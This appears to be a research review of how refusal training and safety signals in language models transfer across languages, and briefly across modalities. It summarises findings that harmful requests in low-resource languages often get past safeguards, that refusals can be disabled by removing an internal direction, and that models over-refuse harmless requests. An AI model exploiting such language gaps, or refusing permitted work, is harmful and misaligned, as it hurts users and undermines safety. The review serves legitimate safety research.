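The two GPT-OSS models gained about as much from reasoning as from fine-tuning, or more, so they must already have been able to understand many of the passages. The standard scoring method compared the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 immediately after the question, and these models did poorly when they had to answer that way. Fine-tuning in Arabic improved their scores in French, so something transferred, but it was probably mostly a way of answering. The evidence comes from one type of test with 100 questions per language. Every prompt also included instructions in Arabic, which the models may have learned to follow better.

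### What a sound claim needs

Anyone who claims that an ability was untrained has to say exactly what was missing from the training data. "PaLM was not trained on Bengali" could mean that its training data contained no Bengali text, no Bengali–English translations, or no questions and answers in Bengali. The first two claims are false, and the published counts don't show whether the third is true.

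The next step is to show that the pairing was missing, either by searching the training data or by controlling what goes into it. A search can miss pairings that the software doesn't recognise. Controlled training gives stronger evidence, especially with artificial languages like those of Riemenschneider and Frank, which cannot appear by accident in web text. However, the results may not apply to large models trained on real languages.

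Researchers also need a comparison model that lacks the supposed source of the ability. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on many languages helps models with tasks about the meanings of words. The researchers left each test language out of the training data in turn and kept the amount of data the same. Under these conditions, a model trained only on English did better than the multilingual models in all four of the other languages tested. Multilingual models had seemed better in earlier comparisons, but they had also trained on the test languages.

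Outsiders can seldom run these checks on a closed model, because they can't search its training data or retrain it without the suspected examples. Downloading a model's weights does not solve the problem, because the weights don't show which texts the model was trained on. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025), a study of how well models define words, could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test definitions in training, and it suggests using only models whose training data is public.

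Even with the training data, retraining takes a lot of computing. Shao and colleagues needed 12 models, each of which took 6,144 hours on a high-end chip, and these were tiny by current standards. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, as the difference between the two smaller versions of PaLM shows. Outsiders can test whether a closed model has an ability, but usually only its developer can find out whether the training data included it.

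## Does refusal training in one language protect the others?

Refusal training in English usually makes a model refuse more harmful requests in other languages too, but this protection tends to be weakest in languages with little training text. The benefit of adding refusal training in the other languages is less clear. The most detailed experiment so far gave opposite results for a small model and a large one.

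### Why ability can reach further than refusal

The standard explanation for the gap comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than refusal training does. When only pretraining covers an input, the model can follow the instructions but responds as if it had never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

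Refusal examples can cover far fewer languages than web text does. Some developers had claimed that safety training generalises across languages, but Wei and colleagues advised caution about how far it does.

Narrow training data cannot fully explain why refusals fail in some languages. Models also learn to follow instructions from a fairly narrow set of fine-tuning examples, and that skill often works in languages the examples barely covered. Refusal may differ because a chat model answers by default and refuses only when it detects harm. If the signal of harm is weak in some language, the model answers.

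Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also argued that making models larger would not close the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training, and could widen it, because a larger model may gain abilities that the training does not cover.

### Early measurements

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, collected 315 harmful requests in English, and native speakers translated them into nine other languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages made up more than 1% of the text, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.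 The requests were plain questions, with no attempt to get around the refusal training.

| Languages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

The English rates amount to two and three requests out of 315. In Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, the rates were 28.25% for GPT-3.5 and 12.7% for GPT-4.

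A year later the pattern was less consistent. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five leading models with 100 harmful requests in each of the 24 official EU languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 gave more harmful answers in languages with less web text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear relationship. However, only three of the languages (Latvian, Irish and Maltese) fall below the 0.1% threshold.

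Kanepajs and colleagues used machine translation, which can make a harmful request harmless. A native speaker checked 19 harmful requests that GPT-4o had answered in Latvian and found that two had lost their harmful meaning. In one, a question about how to "take advantage of marginalized groups" in business had become a question about how to make use of the groups' advantages.

### Results from 2026

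Large gaps persist in some open models. The one that Ivanova tested refused nearly all harmful requests in English but very few in Tajik.

The evidence of a gap in a commercial model is weaker. According to *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. But the test had only 14 requests per language, so one answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The drop from English is too large to dismiss, but the order of the four African languages could easily be chance.

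A model with a low refusal rate may still give users little harmful help. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models in ten African languages with safe and unsafe requests based on local situations. When the models gave no help with an unsafe request, it was often because their answer was too poor to be useful. This protection could disappear as models get better at a language, unless their refusals improve as well.

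Government institutes found a smaller gap in a joint test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and on average found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The gap may look small partly because the test included harmless requests, which make any difference in refusals look smaller, and because many of the languages have plenty of web text.

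An AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Most studies of refusal across languages rely on AI judges, so similar errors may affect their results.

Some newer commercial models refuse harmful requests at almost the same rate across major languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests across nine language configurations, including ones with Spanish and Chinese. This is not necessarily transfer, because OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse in those languages directly. To measure transfer, researchers have to control which languages the refusal training covers.

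### The RefusEU experiment

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this for 12 European languages. They started from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Other developers had disabled refusals in both by removing the internal direction associated with refusing. They then taught the models to refuse again, using examples in different mixes of languages.

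The researchers used language models to build the examples, a dataset called RefusEU. One set of models wrote harmful requests in 14 categories, and the researchers kept only those that two safety classifiers both labelled harmful. Each request came with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, every preferred answer was a refusal. The rejected answers were less consistently harmful, and the reviewer judged 96 of the 100 Polish ones dangerous but only 57 of the German ones.

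The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In its standard form, it compares the model's current probability P of each answer with the probability P₀ before training:

margin = log [P(refusal) / P₀(refusal)] − log [P(harmful reply) / P₀(harmful reply)]

error = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

The number β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the error responds to the margin. At the start, the margin is 0 and the error is 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful reply a tenth as likely, the margin rises to 4.6 and the error falls to 0.49. When all the examples are in English, the error does not depend on how the model answers in Slovenian, so any change in its Slovenian answers is transfer.

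Krasnodębska and colleagues compared four mixes and tested each model on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The table shows average attack success rates. The six "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the six "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Refusal training | Examples | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 8B, all | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller | 70B, all |
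|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals disabled | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 59.38% | 67.17% | 68.69% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |
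| Meta's original model | Unknown | 2.02% | 18.49% | 10.25% | 1.61% | 4.42% | 3.01% |

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the 70B model, the remaining ones were concentrated in a few languages, with rates of harmful answers of 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training without English also reduced the rate in English, to about 2.4% in both models.

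For the 8B model, English-only training beat Meta's own safety training by a wide margin in the smaller languages. But the comparison favors the retrained models, because the test requests came from the same process as the training examples.

Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that training in English alone is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. Their results support this for the 70B model but not for the 8B model. They state that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their table the balanced mix has the highest of the four averages for the 8B model. The 8B averages differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so chance variation in training could account for their order.

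The results also provide little evidence about languages such as Tajik. The paper calls all six smaller languages low-resource, but by the Common Crawl thresholds, Polish and Czech are high-resource and only Latvian is low-resource.

### More languages or more examples?

The balanced mix had 12 times as many examples as the English-only mix. For the 70B model, the average rate fell with each larger mix, so the amount of data could explain the ranking just as well as the choice of languages. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model on either 34,668 English examples or 2,889 examples spread over all 12 languages.

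The choice of languages, not just the amount of data, seems to have mattered for the 70B model. Moving from English to the six larger languages multiplied the data by six but reduced the rate in the smaller languages only from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the smaller languages then doubled the data and reduced the rate to 0.77%. This isn't conclusive, since more examples in the larger languages might also have reduced it.

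In a further set of runs, Krasnodębska and colleagues did keep the amount of data equal, training the 8B model on one language at a time. For five of the training languages, the table shows the average result across all 12 test languages.

| Training language | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| English | 2.5% |
| French | 3.5% |
| German | 5.8% |
| Polish | 8.1% |
| Latvian | 20.8% |

Of the 12 training languages, English gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers. For seven of the other 11 languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. For example, the rate of harmful answers in Latvian was 6.16% after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. Transfer from Latvian to English was weaker, and the model trained in Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests.

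Refusal training in one language often helped in related languages, but not reliably. The rate in Spanish was 2.07% after training in Portuguese and 12.36% after training in Italian. Training in English did better than either, with a rate of 0.43%.

Part of the English advantage may come from the model answering in the wrong language. When requests were in the six smaller languages, the 8B model replied in the same language less than half the time after English-only training, compared with about 70% after balanced training. A model that answers a Slovak request in English can directly use the refusals it learned in English. An English refusal still blocks the harmful answer, though the user may not be able to read the explanation. GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, had an attack success rate of at most 1.9% in every language, and it usually refused in English whatever the language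 of the request. The 70B Llama models almost always used the right language, so switching to English cannot explain their results.

Another complication is that the starting models had already been through Meta's safety training. Removing one direction disables refusals, but the model may keep other things it learned, such as an association between harmful requests in French and refusal. English examples might then revive old behaviour in French instead of creating it. In the 70B model, English-only training worked best in the six larger languages, which are the six EU languages that Kanepajs and colleagues list as officially supported by Llama 3. This fits the idea, but those languages also have the most training text, which could produce the same pattern without any leftover safety training.

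### Toxic language

Starting from models with little or no safety training avoids much of this problem. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) did this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, using several base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as chat assistants. They trained these models with DPO on 24,576 English examples, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts likely to provoke abuse or obscenity, in 17 languages, and generated 25 short continuations of each.

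For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The smaller reduction in the larger models probably has to do with the training method, which adjusted less than 2% of their weights. The effect in mGPT was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages for which it had the least training text.

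Training against toxicity may transfer across languages more easily than refusal training because the model only has to stop producing toxic text, and any inoffensive continuation counts as a success. Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words in many languages, and training in English reduced these neurons' activity in all of those languages. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then respond in a particular way, and either step can fail in a new language.

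Transfer also varies with the task in other kinds of preference training. Li and colleagues cite one study in which training mostly in English made models worse at answering questions in other languages, and another in which English feedback improved summaries in other languages.

Differences between the tests may explain some of the contrast. Toxicity-scoring software looks for insulting or obscene language, but instructions for a crime may contain neither. The software also covered only high- and medium-resource languages. English-only refusal training also worked well in the larger languages of the RefusEU experiment, so the toxicity result might be weaker if it included languages such as Tajik.

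Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their 8B models on RTP-LX, the same collection of toxicity prompts. The average rate of harmful output fell from 18.12% to 0.99% after English-only refusal training and to 2.23% after balanced multilingual training. On a second toxicity test, both kinds of training reduced the rate from about 19% to 3%. English-only training therefore reduced toxicity at least as well as multilingual training in the 8B model, where it had also done better on refusals. The 70B model would be a more useful comparison because its refusals transferred unevenly, but the published toxicity results cover only the 8B model.

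### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would resist every attack but be useless. The RefusEU training could teach a model to refuse harmless requests too, because every example paired a harmful request with a refusal. Average scores on a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge changed by less than half a percentage point, but such questions give a model little reason to refuse. The researchers also used a model to grade answers to harmless writing tasks for fluency and correctness, but they did not report how many of those answers were refusals. The two published sets of grades also contain identical blocks of numbers, which suggests a copying error.

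Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of them harmful requests. The average attack success rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. Raising the share of harmful requests made the model safer still, but less accurate on general questions.

Ordinary questions rarely trigger refusals in any language. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models declined medical questions in nine languages, with 400 questions per language. GPT-4o declined none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none.

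Over-refusal is much more common when a harmless request looks dangerous. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of such requests. The clearest difference between languages was that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African ones. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss many cases where users don't get help.

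Kanepajs and colleagues also tested 100 harmless but suspicious-looking requests in each of the 24 EU languages. They found no evidence that models refused these more often in languages with less web text. Refusal rates varied far more by model, with roughly 37% for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered more harmful requests in some languages, but they did not refuse clearly fewer harmless ones in those languages. The tendency to refuse harmless requests may therefore carry over to languages where protection against harmful ones does not.

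The causes of over-refusal may also differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to rewrite hate speech without the hateful language wrongly refused more often in Spanish than in other languages. Swear words appeared in over 30% of the Spanish texts that Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused to rewrite, but in fewer than 8% of the French ones for every model. The models may be reacting to individual words in Spanish and misreading the whole request in French. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how common swear words were in the texts the models agreed to rewrite.

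## What inside a model decides whether a refusal carries over?

A refusal learned in English carries over to another language if harmful requests in that language produce a similar signal inside the model and the signal is strong enough for the later layers to turn it into a refusal. Refusals often fail to carry over to low-resource languages, and researchers disagree about whether the signal in those languages is weak or missing.

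### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this single direction strongly affects refusals in many chat models, at least in English. The activity comes from the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer. Each layer gives a different direction, so researchers keep the one that affects refusals most. They can measure refusal by how likely the answer is to begin with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry":

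refusal score = log [P(refusal word) / P(any other word)]

The score is above zero if the answer is more likely than not to begin with a refusal word.

The name is slightly misleading, because the direction comes from comparing two kinds of request rather than comparing refusals with answers. It may represent that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or some of both. Several later studies call the same difference a harmfulness direction. Using a single direction is also a simplification. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five directions together did not fully capture how two small models refuse requests in general.

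### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They first measured how often three chat models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was safer but still answered 56.6% in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English.

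They then computed a refusal direction for each language and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Interfering with the direction from one language also affected refusals in the others. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

One step in the method makes parallel directions more likely. Before computing the directions, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests with a refusal score below zero. The directions therefore describe requests the model already tended to refuse, and are less informative about those it answered.

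If the directions are parallel, something else must explain why models answer more harmful requests in some languages. Wang and colleagues proposed that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance to other requests of the same kind and b the average distance to requests of the other kind:

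score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 3 and b is 4, the score is 0.25. The average over all requests is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. Of those four, Yoruba scored highest and German lowest, although the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact group, which raises the score even when the two groups are close together. This measure of separation therefore cannot explain on its own which languages are safe.

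### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Separation score | Harmful requests answered | After strengthening the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
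| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

This model was least safe in the languages with the poorest separation. The last column shows that the later layers can still produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik if the signal is strong enough, though only for some requests. Strengthening the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which this test did not measure because it used only harmful ones.

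Ivanova also took directions from the low-resource languages and tested whether interfering with them affected refusals elsewhere. High starting rates make such results easy to misread. After interference with the Tajik direction, the model answered 88.6% of harmful requests in Bashkir, which looks like a large effect. But it had answered 87.9% before. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing the change by the largest change possible:

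effect = (rate after − rate before) / (100% − rate before)

Here the effect is 0.7/12.1, so the intervention removed only about 6% of the remaining refusals. By this measure, the English direction affected most of the remaining refusals in every language, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. The results for Tajik are more mixed, since the same formula gives its direction an effect of about 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. Weak directions from Bashkir and Tajik would not be surprising, because the model refuses so few harmful requests in those languages that the difference between the two averages may contain little related to refusal.

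The signal may also lie in a different layer. At the layer that Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were better aligned in later layers. For Tajik, the best match was in earlier layers. Translation errors may also have affected the results, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of Bashkir or Tajik.

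### Detecting harm without refusing

A model may fail to refuse harmful requests even when its representations separate them from harmless ones. As described earlier, Aziz and colleagues found that a direction computed from ten high-resource languages still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones. They scored each request by its position along this direction, then calculated how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one. The figure was above 85% for most languages, compared with 50% for guessing. The languages above 85% included some in which the models refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

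However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose that the model refuses requests that score above 7, and that in English harmless requests score about 2 and harmful ones about 10. If harmless requests in Khmer score about 1 and harmful ones about 5, the two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced a similar gap through the layers of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a middle layer, the direction from harmless to harmful requests was almost the same in English as in the other languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. But the distance between harmless and harmful requests was 37 in English, compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages.

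When the model actually refused, its activity changed mostly in the last layers, in a direction almost at right angles to the harm direction. This change also seemed to depend on different parts of the network in different languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each piece of text with only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of these ten with each Indian language in the middle layer, but at most two in the last layer. The model may therefore detect harm in a similar way across languages but produce refusals in a more language-specific way.

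Models differ in how much their languages share the features linked to harmful or harmless answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that predicted these answers in eight languages. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, although the features were most informative in later layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese still shared many of them near the output. English shared the fewest in the late layers of all three models. The study compared only the top five features of each kind, so it may have missed other shared ones.

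### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, argue that models can represent what a harmful request is about without connecting it to refusal. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each that sounded more natural in the local culture.

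For each language, the researchers computed the difference r between the average activity for harmful and harmless requests. They then measured how much of the English direction it retained:

retained signal = 100% × (r · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

If harmful requests move the activity 10 units along this direction in English but 2 units in Twi, Twi retains 20%. A negative figure means harmful requests move the activity the opposite way. The table shows the results for the translated requests.

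| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%, and the localised requests gave similar results. Within each language, however, the directions for the translated and localised versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the two versions as having the same meaning but did not link that meaning to refusal. If so, even a model that understood these languages better would still need a connection between the harmful content and the activity that triggers refusals.

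The near-identical directions are weak evidence of understanding. Both come from subtracting the same average for harmless requests, so any difference between the harmful questions and the harmless texts, such as style, makes the two directions more alike. The wording can also be very close. The two versions of one Swahili request, for help opening a fake bank account, differ only in the word for "fake".

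The choice of harmless requests may also explain the low retained signal. They came from different datasets for different languages, including a collection of English–Twi translations for Twi and a set of instructions for Swahili. The difference between harmful and harmless requests may therefore reflect topic and style as well as harm, and topic and style would vary by language. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the same harmless requests into every language.

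The paper's main example of a model understanding a request but not refusing it is also doubtful. Oppong and colleagues describe a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral agreed to help find a buyer for stolen goods. But according to the note with the example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and only partly understood the other.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* checked directly whether four models with 3 to 14 billion weights understood requests. When the models understood a request, harmful answers were about as common in four lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). When they did not understand, the rate was lower in those languages (53.7%) than in English (63.8%). The lower overall rate of harmful answers in the lower-resource languages therefore came from misunderstanding, not from more refusals.

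### Strengthening the signal

If the harm signal is present but weak, making it stronger should restore refusals. Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction in Sarvam-30B at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, and 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for only about 13% of the harmful requests. The samples were small, so the true rates could plausibly be from 50% to 78% for harmful requests and from 1% to 13% for harmless ones. Strengthening the signal only once, before the answer began, had no lasting effect.

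Developers can also build the change into a model's weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine models without further training. The largest gain was in Yi-6B-Chat, which went from refusing 81.3% of harmful requests to 99.5%. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, had the largest drop in harmless requests answered, from 98.6% to 91.4%. The paper does not report results by language, so it does not show whether the method narrows the gap between languages.

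Strengthening the harmfulness direction for every request also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones, so Aziz and colleagues added a classifier to decide whether a request is harmful. They trained it on high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The software strengthens the direction if the classifier labels a request harmful and removes it otherwise. The table shows average refusal rates for three models in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods of adjusting a model's activity, were given the same examples.

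| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| Adjusted classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% |

AdaSteer refused more harmful requests than CAST, but it also refused more than half of the harmless ones. The new method did best overall but still failed to refuse a third of harmful requests. In Gemma, 94% of these failures occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful request harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the software had strengthened the direction. Better detection would therefore fix most of the failures in Gemma but not in Qwen, where the step from signal to refusal also seems to fail.

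The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, its average refusal rate for harmful requests in these languages fell from 32.5% to about 24%. An adjustment tuned only on well-resourced languages can therefore make a model less safe in others.

Changing safety features can also change the language of the answer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones while the models answered in Vietnamese. In Llama, the share of harmful answers fell by 6.3 percentage points and almost all the text stayed in Vietnamese. In Qwen, the share of harmful answers fell by 4 points, but the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. Qwen's safety features overlapped much more than Llama's with the features that represent the language.

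### Training the shared pathways

Another approach is to train the parts of the network that take part in refusals in several languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for neurons that support refusals both in English and in another language, and *Safety Kernel* (2026) looked for a small set common to all the languages it studied. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also traced connections between such neurons. They counted two neurons in neighbouring layers as part of a safety pathway if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. Disabling the pathways that a language shared with English increased harmful answers far more than disabling an equal number of random pathways.

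They then trained only the weights in the English pathways, less than 1% of each model, on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on one test fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili. On a harder test it fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili.

Miao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when training in one language helps another. For a small training step on English alone:

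change in the other language's error ≈ −η × Σ (g_English × g_other)

Here η is the step size, and the sum runs over the trained weights. For each weight, g is the rate at which a language's error rises as the weight increases. If the same change to a weight reduces the error in both languages, the product of their g values is positive, and the English step's change to that weight also reduces the other language's error. If reducing the two errors requires opposite changes, the English step's change raises the other language's error. Two languages can therefore use the same pathway without benefiting from each other's training.

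To test transfer to new languages, the researchers left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of the refusal training, one at a time. In Gemma, the average attack success rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on the harder test. However, Gemma may have seen refusal examples in these languages during Google's original safety training.

Choosing the safety pathways helped more in Gemma than in Llama. On the harder test, training random pathways of the same size reduced Gemma's attack success rate from 10.9% to 9.6%, while training the safety pathways reduced it to 2.5%. In Llama, training random pathways reduced the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the safety pathways reduced it to 5.0%. Much of Llama's improvement therefore came from the refusal examples rather than the choice of weights. In Llama, training shared neurons without tracing their connections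 also worked nearly as well as training the safety pathways.

Training the pathways had mixed effects on how often the models refused harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that look dangerous, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3 8B. All three models refused less than 1% of ordinary knowledge questions in several languages. Neither test measures how often the models refuse harmless but suspicious-looking requests in Bengali or Swahili, where the training changed their behaviour most.

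### "Universal" or "illusion"?

The claims in the two titles mostly concern different languages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues call the refusal direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Oppong and colleagues limit their claim of an illusion to four low-resource languages and models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Both studies found a clear signal in English, but also found that this does not guarantee protection in low-resource languages.

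Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues describe a direction shared across languages, along which harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated in some languages. Oppong and colleagues describe safety representations that are mostly specific to each language. The results of Aziz and colleagues favour a shared signal that is weaker in some languages, at least for Amharic and Swahili. They tested both languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Oppong and colleagues also used, and found that harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones along the direction taken from high-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues report negative figures for Amharic in these models, which imply the reverse. Aziz and colleagues made the better controlled comparison because they translated the same harmless requests into every language, though the two studies also used different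 layers.

A weak signal may not explain the missing refusals in every language. Bashkir and Tajik had separation scores close to zero in Ivanova's experiment, and strengthening the English direction restored only about half of the missing refusals. The cause in Hausa and Twi remains uncertain because Aziz and colleagues did not test those languages. Researchers could settle this by repeating the African-language study with the same harmless requests in every language, then strengthening the English direction and counting how many harmful and harmless requests the models refuse.

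## Do abilities and refusals carry over to images, audio and video?

Abilities and refusals can both carry over to new modalities (types of input or output, such as text, images, audio and video), but abilities do so more reliably. Most models that accept images or sound are built on a language model and keep its internal signal for refusing, but a harmful picture often activates that signal too weakly to trigger a refusal.

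### Images as the hub

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) brought six modalities into one shared representation: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Of the 15 possible pairs of modalities, the researchers trained on only the five that include images. Such pairs occur naturally, since web images come with text and videos come with sound.

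Each modality had its own encoder, which turned an input into a list of numbers. The image and text encoders came from OpenCLIP, a model already trained on billions of captioned images, and the researchers left them unchanged. They trained the other four encoders to place each input close to the image that came with it. For an image q and its matching input k:

error = −log [e^(q·k/τ) / (e^(q·k/τ) + Σ e^(q·kⱼ/τ))]

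The sum runs over inputs kⱼ that belong to other images, and τ controls how strongly the error responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are two wrong inputs. If all three similarities are equal, the error is 1.10. If the right input has a similarity of 0.8 and the wrong ones each have 0.2, the error falls to 0.09.

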